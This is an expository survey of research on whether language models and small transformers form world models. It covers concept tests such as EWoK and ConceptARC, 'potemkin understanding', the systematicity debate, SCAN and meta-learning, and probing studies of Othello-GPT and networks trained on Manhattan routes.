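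*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* tests relations like these directly. It targets particular concepts, such as *left*, *right*, *help* and *deceive*, with *minimal pairs*, which are texts that differ only in the respect being tested. The model has to match each ending with the opening that makes it plausible. Here is an invented item, with the probabilities a network might give each ending.

| Ending | After "The cup is left of the plate" | After "The cup is right of the plate" |
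|---|---|---|
| "The plate is right of the cup" | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| "The plate is left of the cup" | 0.002 | 0.003 |

This network passes, because each ending is more probable after the opening it fits. The first ending is more probable than the second in both columns, perhaps because its wording is more common, but this doesn't affect the result because each row compares the same ending after different openings. A network that ignored the opening would give each ending the same probability in both columns, and one that favoured words from the opening would get both rows wrong.

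The openings use almost the same words, so knowing which words tend to go together is not much help. A network might still pass this item with a verbal trick, such as always swapping "left" and "right". EWoK makes such tricks easier to detect because researchers can fill the same template with different objects, people and places.

The published set has 4,374 items in 11 domains. EWoK tested 20 models with downloadable weights and collected 12,480 human measurements for comparison. Every model did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. This may be because people write at length about who helped or deceived whom but seldom say where objects are. The pattern also fits Yildirim and Paul's idea that a network learns as much of a world model as helps it predict its training text. The largest model had 70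 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC tests concepts with coloured grids instead of sentences. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The test covers 16 concepts, such as *inside and outside* or *same and different*. Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks.

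Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the tasks to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team included Mitchell, whose principles for testing AI include looking beyond accuracy. Each model had to produce the finished grid and state its rule in words, and the researchers scored the two separately. The models received the grids either as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In some runs they could write and run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study in which people saw images.

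| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids, images and Python | Intended rules, images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested | not tested |

o3 scored higher with text than people did with images. Claude's text score rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if we also accept correct grids in the wrong format, such as rows with extra brackets, so most of its apparent gap with people came from formatting errors rather than its concepts.

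The researchers sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and the rule gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, about shapes stacked on top of one another, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the box around it. That works only if the covered shape has the most gaps.

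When the models worked from text and could use Python, 72.7% of o3's correct grids came with the intended rule, as did 72.4% of Gemini's and 80.3% of Claude's. The figure for people was 91.1%, which excludes the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be 74%, lower than Claude's. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and the models could be much smaller than the reported one. The earlier study also kept no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

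People's rules more often mentioned shapes, squares and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. Some of this difference may come from the format, since the models read the puzzles as rows of digits. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they also had to work from digits.

An unintended rule that depends on arbitrary digits will fail when someone changes the digits, so using one is more than a failure to think like the test's designers. Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two harder sets of grid puzzles, after replacing each digit with a symbol such as an exclamation mark. On ARC-AGI-1, accuracy in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%.

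This suggests that GPT-5.2 depended partly on the digits, though it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them. The symbols might also be harder to process for some other reason, and testing a version with letters would help check this. Beger and colleagues did not run newer models on ConceptARC itself.

With images, accuracy underestimates what the models had worked out. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, but the researchers' breakdown implies that it stated the intended rule on about 30% of the tasks. Models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Still, o3 found the intended rule less often from images than from text, so trouble with drawing the answer can't fully explain its low accuracy on images.

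The models' stated rules matched their own grids in more than 90% of the cases that the researchers could check, but a model could still have produced a grid in a different way from the one it described. The researchers also ran 48 of the tasks three times from text. Each model's overall scores stayed about the same, but its rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54 to 56% of the tasks. A model that finds the intended rule on one run and a shortcut on the next can form the right concept, but doesn't do so reliably.

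### Defining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will usually assume that the student can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out when this assumption is justified. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and write *f\** for the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get them all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. If *S* is a keystone and *f* is a human interpretation, then

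*f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S* implies *f = f\**

The implication can fail for a language model, because a model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly but make mistakes elsewhere. This is called potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only façades.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They first asked for definitions, which the models gave correctly 94.2% of the time. They then asked the models to classify examples, to write examples that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it became, or stopped being, an example. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing.

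The classification figure is twice the models' error rate, which the researchers doubled so that a model that guesses, and is wrong half the time, would score 1. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, criticises the doubling and points out that the study has no human baseline. Its author also argues that people can define a concept without understanding it, since students memorise definitions to pass exams. The post halves all three failure rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling the rate only for tasks where a guess has an even chance of being right, and their note on the results mentions only classification. The author still takes the study as some evidence that language models generalise badly, and doubts that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time.

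The missing baseline matters because the study's main claim is that no human would combine these right and wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a Nash equilibrium fail to find one. Their framework also treats every error as part of a fixed interpretation, but a person who knows what a haiku is can still miscount syllables, and so might a language model.

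The researchers partly addressed this by asking each model to write an example or non-example of a concept, then asking it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. A model with an unusual but stable concept should give consistent answers. With the doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 2%. Much of GPT-4o's trouble was therefore with reliability.

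In another test, each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded its own answers. One model correctly worked out that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, then did not grade its own answer as correct. The models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test misses cases where a model makes the same mistake in answering and grading. But they also asked the models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose. A model that accidentally wrote a right one would count as misunderstanding the concept, even though it had only failed to follow the instruction.

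A model can also use a concept consistently but differently from people. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself about its own examples, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks. It may have had stable concepts that differ from ours, or it may have failed for other reasons. Asking for the same edits in different words would help distinguish these explanations. If its concept is stable but different from ours, it should repeat the same mistake rather than make it only occasionally, like a person who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables.

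Of these tasks, editing comes closest to a test of depth. For example, a story might describe someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, which is the sunk cost fallacy. Editing the story so that staying makes sense requires knowing which fact makes it a fallacy and what would follow from changing that fact. Grouping robins with sparrows or reciting a definition does not require such knowledge. A model's concepts can therefore be neatly organised while its world model is shallow. The failures at editing are stronger evidence of shallowness in the models of that time than their weak grasp of which birds are typical.

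## Whether a model can combine known parts in new ways

Someone who knows how penguins live and how a broken wing affects a robin can work out how a broken wing would affect a penguin, even if they have never read about such a case. Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of known parts *compositional generalisation*. A world model needs it because familiar things often occur in new combinations, and no training text covers them all.

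### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument that neural networks are the wrong kind of thing to explain this ability. They published it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* in 1988, when a group of researchers called connectionists had begun to model the mind as a neural network instead of a system of symbols and rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

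1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind should explain it.
3. Symbols explain it. If a thought is built from parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, a mind that can build one of these thoughts has everything it needs to build the other.
4. Neural networks don't explain it. A network need not represent John, Mary and loving as separate parts, so it could learn one thought without the other.
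5. So the mind is not just a neural network. At most, a network is the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

To support the first premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker can say only one of the two. They thought animals were systematic too, and were willing to bet that nobody would find a creature that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but not the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

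Connectionists mostly disputed the fourth premise. Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needed explaining and proposed networks that tie each item to its role. Suppose a network represents John by the numbers (2, 5) and Mary by (4, 1). If it adds them, it gets (6, 6) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so the two thoughts can't be distinguished. Smolensky's method first multiplies each person's numbers by numbers for their role, say (1, 0) for the lover and (0, 1) for the loved, and then adds the results. "John loves Mary" becomes a grid with John's numbers in the first column and Mary's in the second, and swapping the columns gives "Mary loves John".

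*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes a dilemma for such replies. A network that can't explain systematicity fails as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of symbols is not an alternative to symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks offered as answers and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

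Kenneth Aizawa disputed the third premise instead, arguing that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. A programmer could write a symbol system with a rule that only John can be the one who loves. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) grant that this is possible, but reply that symbols are systematic by default and somebody would have to add the restriction on purpose.

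They also insist that the challenge was always about more than behaviour. If a group of minds had a language of exactly four sentences, the easiest way to store it would be as a list. Every mind with the full list would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why no mind has only three of the sentences.

That is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, but it matters less for judging a language model. A tester wants to know whether this particular model can handle new combinations, not why all minds of its kind must be able to. If a network turns out to implement a system of symbols, that doesn't count against its world model, since symbols might be an excellent way to build one.

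### Held-out combinations and held-out lengths

A small invented language can turn the argument into a test. It has four verbs: "jump", "walk", "run" and "dax". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 12 phrases. "And" can join any phrase to any other or to itself, which makes another 144. A learner who grasps the rules could understand all 156 commands from seven examples: the four verbs, "jump twice", "jump thrice" and "jump and walk". A fifth verb would add 84 commands. The same learner would need one more example to understand them all, while someone working from a phrase book would have to memorise each one.

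Testers can hold back certain combinations, for instance by teaching "dax" only on its own and then asking for "dax twice". They can also hold back commands by length. In this language, 108 of the commands call for up to four actions. A learner could be trained on those and tested on the other 48, such as "jump thrice and walk thrice", which calls for six.

The rules that would get a learner through both tests look like this:

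*translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)*

Combining the words and then translating the phrase into actions gives the same result as translating each word and then combining the actions. This is the homomorphism condition again, applied to phrases and their meanings instead of rooms and steps. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that linguists describe compositional meaning the same way.

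Vegner and colleagues grade such tests on a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A learner with *weak* systematicity can understand "Mary loves John" if it has already seen Mary as the lover and John as the loved in other sentences. A learner with *strong* systematicity can also understand a word in a position where it has never seen it before. "Dax twice" requires more than weak systematicity, because the learner has never seen "dax" next to "twice" or any similar word.

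### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a larger language of this kind, called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, then walk three times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a command one word at a time, and tested them on commands they had left out of the training.

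| Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands with "turn left", after seeing it only alone | 90.3% |
| Longer commands with "jump", after seeing it only alone | 1.2% |

On the random split, one network got about 93% of the test commands right after training on only 4% of the commands. But a random split is an easy test. Even when the researchers trained on just 2% of the commands, the training set contained every simple command that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", an average of eight times each.

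The gap between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing, because the networks had seen the left turn in many sequences, from commands such as "walk left", but had seen the jump only by itself. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%. Someone who knew the rule would not need 32 examples. One network also translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

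The networks' internal activity suggests that "jump" was so hard because they had not grouped it with the other verbs. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the representation of "run" scored 0.73 with "look", while the closest match for "jump" scored only 0.15.

The results are now dated, and the test has weaknesses. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. Vegner and colleagues cite this work and say that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations.

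### Practising on a hundred thousand small languages

Lake and Baroni later trained a small transformer to combine known parts in new ways (*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, 2023). They used *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The transformer trained on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own rules. For each language, it read some examples and then answered questions about new commands. At test time the researchers froze its weights, so it had to work out an unfamiliar language from the examples it was given.

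They gave people the same test. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means three red circles, and "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and answered 10 questions.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
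| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave exactly one circle per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors on "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network made humanlike mistakes, though in different proportions. It resembled people partly because Lake and Baroni had trained it on right answers mixed with humanlike wrong ones, at about the rate they had seen in people. When they took the network's most probable answer each time, the best version got everything right.

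A variant of the method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test to 0.22%, compared with 99% for an ordinary transformer. But it failed every time on SCAN's longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new language resembles the ones the network practised on, but doesn't extend to kinds of generalisation the network hasn't practised.

Two groups of critics think even that is too generous. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the rules of the 200 validation languages with those of the training languages. They found that 179 of the 200 had a combination of rules that the network had already met, if we ignore which word or colour goes with which meaning. On its worst language, the network answered only 41% of questions correctly and kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

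Goodale and Mascarenhas took the language that people had learned, kept its examples and generated 100 new questions. They tested a version of the network trained only on right answers, trying every assignment of words to colours and rules. The network was right under every assignment on 51 questions, under only some on 24 and under none on 25. Some of the wrong answers may be due to ambiguity, since a command such as "red surround blue after blue thrice" can be read in two ways. For commands of that form, 46% of the network's answers matched the intended reading, 24% matched the other and 30% matched neither.

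The network had practised only on rules whose output was two to eight circles long. It could learn a word that meant "repeat five times" but not one that meant "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any four-circle rules, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, though it had practised with three and five. They didn't test people, but they expect people would fill this gap easily. It would be very surprising if that were wrong.

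The 2023 study still weakens the fourth premise of the systematicity argument, because an ordinary transformer with no built-in symbols learned to combine words about as well as people on the original test. Its learning was closely tied to the range of its practice, much as Yildirim and Paul would expect of a network that learns only as much as its training rewards.

### Scale, varied examples and written steps

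Goodale and Mascarenhas report that GPT-4 scored 58% on the 2023 task, but that model is long out of date. Current models can combine known steps in new ways in some domains, as Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. To find out what makes this easier or harder, researchers mostly train small networks from scratch, because then they know exactly which combinations the network has seen.

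Making the network bigger has had mixed effects. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes work by Qiu and colleagues in which larger language models, after extra training on a task, generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Larger models did do better when they learned the task from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with the extra training still did better than them. On the visual puzzles in *COGITAO* (2025), performance showed no noticeable gain as networks grew from 1 million to 25 million weights. These are tiny networks, and the paper notes that other researchers have found signs that scale helps.

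The variety of the training examples may matter more than their number. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately for networks that classify images. Seeing more different combinations pushed the networks towards representations in which the parts simply add up, while more data alone did not bring the same benefit. If a network represents a picture as a colour part plus a shape part, then

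*blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle*

and it can represent a blue square without having seen one. With ten colours and ten shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations fix the other 81. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, which suggests that their representations have this structure only in part.

Writing out reasoning steps helps models solve longer problems than those they were trained on. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes networks that had to apply a series of operations to a sequence of symbols. Networks trained to write out each step handled longer series than any in their training, while those trained to give only the final answer did not. For this to work, the written steps had to record enough about the current state of the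 sequence to work out the next one. A long problem then becomes a string of short, familiar ones, each taking one state to the next, as a world model's transition rule does. Experiments with school mathematics problems suggested the same.

But some combinations are hard even at lengths seen in training. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) gave networks two 6-by-6 boards of digits and asked for a series of moves that would turn one into the other. A move might shift a row, swap two columns or rotate a block of four cells. With 86 possible moves, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ series of up to nine moves. The networks trained on 30 million examples, about one for every nine billion possible series.

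The largest network, with 88 million weights, solved 79.6% of the problems in an ordinary test made of new random series. It solved 55.3% of TranSGrid, a test that Qi and colleagues designed so that moves often hide or cancel one another's effects. It solved 95.9% of the problems built from one to four moves, 54.3% of those with five to eight, and 15.8% of those with nine to twelve. Only the last group includes series longer than any in training.

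Qi and colleagues then made the task easier in two ways. In one version the moves interfered with each other less, and in the other they gave the network every move but the last. Either change brought the success rate back to about the level of the ordinary test. Older tests such as SCAN have both simplifications, because "twice" means the same thing whatever comes before it and the command spells out what to do. A good score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence that a system could combine actions whose effects depend on one another, as most what-if questions about the physical world require.

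Size made a clear difference. The smallest network, with about a million weights, solved only 16.1% of TranSGrid. Qi and colleagues trained all seven of their networks from scratch to output the moves directly, so we can't infer from the results how well a large reasoning model would do.

### When two robot arms lift at once

In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models that take in both images and text on combinations of physical events. They drew on comparative psychology to build the test, WM-ABench, which has more than 100,000 questions about simulated scenes. A typical question shows a scene and an action, and the model must choose which of four pictures comes next. To block shortcuts, the researchers made the wrong pictures look much like the right one by simulating a different action or starting scene.

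Three of the benchmark's tasks combine events. Two balls hit a third from different directions, or two robot arms push or lift the same object together. The benchmark also has tasks with a single collision, push or lift.

| Event | Best model, single event | Best model, combined | People, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 47.5% | 40.2% | 84% |
| Push | 33.5% | 51.3% | 88% |
| Lift | 91.9% | 51.0% | 100% |

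Gao and colleagues count the results as a failure of compositional reasoning, but only the lifting task supports that conclusion well. The models hadn't mastered single collisions or pushes, so we can't tell whether they could have combined them. With lifting, Qwen2-VL was right 91.9% of the time about one arm and only 41.8% about two (chance is 25%), so it seems to have understood one arm but failed to combine two. But it may just have had trouble making out a picture with two arms.

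The same study also found that models tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones, and that changing the colour of objects affected how well the models counted them. A system that confuses colour with speed will misjudge some combinations of the two, even if it has seen many examples of each. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

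Passing a test rules out memorised combinations only if the model has seen the parts but not the combinations. Testers can rarely check either condition when a model was trained on much of the web. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that GPT-4 did much worse than its reported scores suggested on programming contest problems that were not in its training text. Searching the training text for the exact question will miss paraphrases of it.

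Invented words help if testers keep making new ones. "Dax twice" was once a safe choice, but by now it must appear in many papers on compositional generalisation. Even with new words, the rules may be familiar, as Woydt and colleagues showed with their 179 languages. Testers therefore need to say what is new about a combination, and a web-trained model that passes may do so because it has seen the same pattern in other words.

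Passing a test doesn't show that a system uses symbols either, since two systems can reach the same answers by different steps. Vegner and colleagues cite animal research as a warning. Psychologists used to test whether animals grasp "same" and "different" by showing them a pair of items, such as two red shapes, and having them choose another pair that matched in the same way. Mike Young and colleagues found that some animals were only responding to how varied the items were. To show that a system uses symbols, researchers would have to look inside it.

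Failures are also ambiguous, because a network might represent the parts separately but not use them at a later stage of processing. People fail too. They got about a fifth of the questions wrong in the 2023 study, and almost everyone has trouble with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, and pointed out that people do better with more time or a pencil and paper. If we make that allowance for people, we should also let language models write out their steps before we conclude that they can't combine what they know.

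Limited memory doesn't explain every failure, though. On one question of fixed length, the network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested was right 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, and 16% when it was yellow.

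## Whether faulty behaviour shows a faulty internal map

A network that gives a wrong answer may have a poor world model, or a good one that it failed to use. Researchers can tell these cases apart most easily in small networks trained on board games or street maps, because they know the true state of the world at every step and can look for it inside the network.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

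In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board, which keep changing.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens such as E3, with a different token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill. The input did not describe a board or show that E3 is next to E4. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the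 four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Linear probes, the simplest kind, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A more powerful probe misclassified as few as 1.7%, but a powerful probe might be reconstructing the board from a record of the moves. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the result did not impress her for this reason. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed this doubt by using linear probes that labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player making the move, instead of black, white or empty. These probes were right 99.5% of the time. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the finding and failed, and she changed her mind.

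To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered its activity until their probe's reading of a single square changed. They compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every illegal move it predicted and every legal move it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board, while predictions that ignored the change would have averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in a legal game (0.06 errors against 2.59), so the network was not simply recalling predictions for familiar positions.

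Mitchell describes a less flattering account of the same network, given by a group of student researchers in mid-2024. They found that Othello-GPT works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One neuron follows roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". Some rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board. Mitchell compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets using circles that moved along other circles. She points out that the network's rules couldn't easily be adapted to a 10-by-10 board.

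These two accounts are compatible. The probes and interventions show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves. The local rules describe how it works out the board from the list of moves. Relying on many local rules does little harm on an ordinary board, where the network hardly ever makes a mistake. But it limits the depth of the world model, because the network has no single rule for trapping discs that could be applied to a bigger board.

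### Telling two places apart by what can follow

Probes and interventions require access to a network's internal activity. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted tests that need only the network's outputs. They first showed that counting legal moves is too lenient a test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, any column is legal until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

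Their own tests treat the world as a *finite automaton*, which is a finite set of states plus a rule for which state each token leads to. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that for any two states of the smallest automaton for a language, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. But that continuation may be many tokens long, so a test that checks only the next token can miss the difference.

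The house with three rooms in a row becomes a suitable automaton if we add a study to the right of the bedroom and make it illegal to walk into an outer wall. Everyone starts in the kitchen, at the left end. The hall and the bedroom both allow a step left or right, so it takes two moves to distinguish them. "Right, right" is legal from the hall, but from the bedroom the second step hits the wall.

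Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The *compression* test takes two routes that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two routes that end in different states and checks whether the continuations the network allows differ where they should. Suppose network A always allows every move, while network B counts steps to the right but ignores steps to the left.

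| Question | Correct answer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which moves can follow "right, right, left"? | Left or right | Left or right | Left or right |
| Compression: can "right, right" follow "right"? Can it follow "right, right, left"? | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | Yes, no |
| Distinction: can "right, right" follow "right"? Can it follow "right, right"? | Yes, no | Yes, yes | Yes, no |

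Both networks get the next move right in the first row. Network A fails the distinction test because it never tells rooms apart. Network B fails the compression test because it treats someone who has gone right, right, left as if they were in the bedroom, when they are back in the hall.

The distinction test also has a score called recall. For the hall and the bedroom, recall is the share a network gets right of the continuations that are legal from the hall but not from the bedroom. Three continuations of up to five moves are legal from the hall but, from the bedroom, hit the wall on the last move: "right, right", "left, right, right, right" and "right, left, right, right". Network A gets none right, so its recall is 0. Network B gets only "right, right", because its count is too high on the others, so its recall is one third.

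Real networks give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a move as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. For each pair of routes in the compression test, they generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the model also allowed them after the other. A single token below 1% failed the pair, which makes the test strict, especially when the continuations are long.

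### Good directions and an impossible map

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and then a list of moves such as north or south-east. One transformer learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. A third learned from "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic.

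| Training routes | Legal next moves | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks score very well on the older measures in the first two columns. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for new pairs of origin and destination, but it did badly on both new tests. The network trained on random walks told different places apart almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike.

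The researchers then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They collected routes for 6,400 pairs of places and used an algorithm that built the map from real streets, adding a false one only when a route made no sense without it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they also inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. The researchers concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

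This seemed to matter in practice when the researchers forced detours. When each move had a 1% chance of being swapped for a random legal one, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when the researchers replaced three moves in four with the legal move it had given the lowest probability.

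The contrast was similar in Othello, where a network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and one trained on human championship games scored 0.00. If the students were right about how Othello-GPT works, the first score also shows that a patchwork of local rules can pass this kind of test.

### A taxi lost on a good map

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activity inside the network trained on random walks and found an accurate map of Manhattan. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern specific to that place. On new rides, they inferred the taxi's position by finding the pattern closest to the network's activity. For 99.6% of the intersections, this was correct at least 90% of the time.

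The model's internal states also encoded the streets. The researchers trained one probe for each direction to predict which intersection a move that way would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. In the homomorphism condition, the first result concerns *h*, the map from places to internal states, and this one concerns *t*, the step from one state to the next.

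To test whether the network uses its map, Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. If the taxi was just south of its destination, and so should go north, they subtracted the pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for the one just east of the destination. If the network relies on this record of position, it should then send the taxi west. For 94% of the intersections they could test, this kind of edit produced the right new move in more than half the scenes. On a smaller set of 200 scenes, it worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used patterns from random intersections.

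They also found a part of the network's activity that encodes the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, at least 99.5% of moves were still legal, but success at reaching the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. Following the streets and heading for a destination therefore depend partly on different representations.

The network had a good map but produced routes that implied an impossible one because its patterns for different intersections overlap. The 4,516 patterns that the researchers extracted are squeezed into a small part of the network's activity, which engineers call *superposition*. Suppose, to simplify, that the pattern for intersection P is (1, 0) and the pattern for Q is (0.8, 0.6). To score each intersection, we multiply its pattern by the current activity, number by number, and add the results. A strong signal for P with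 some noise might be (5, 1), which scores 5 for P and 4.6 for Q. If the signal fades and the noise stays the same, the activity might be (1, 1), which scores 1 for P and 1.4 for Q. The network then acts partly as if the taxi were at Q.

Many such slips are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. If P and Q both allow a left turn, a left turn chosen for Q is also legal at P. The network also estimates the taxi's position from a running record of where it has been, so it can recover a few moves later. But a bigger slip can make the network confuse the intersection with one that has different exits and choose an illegal move.

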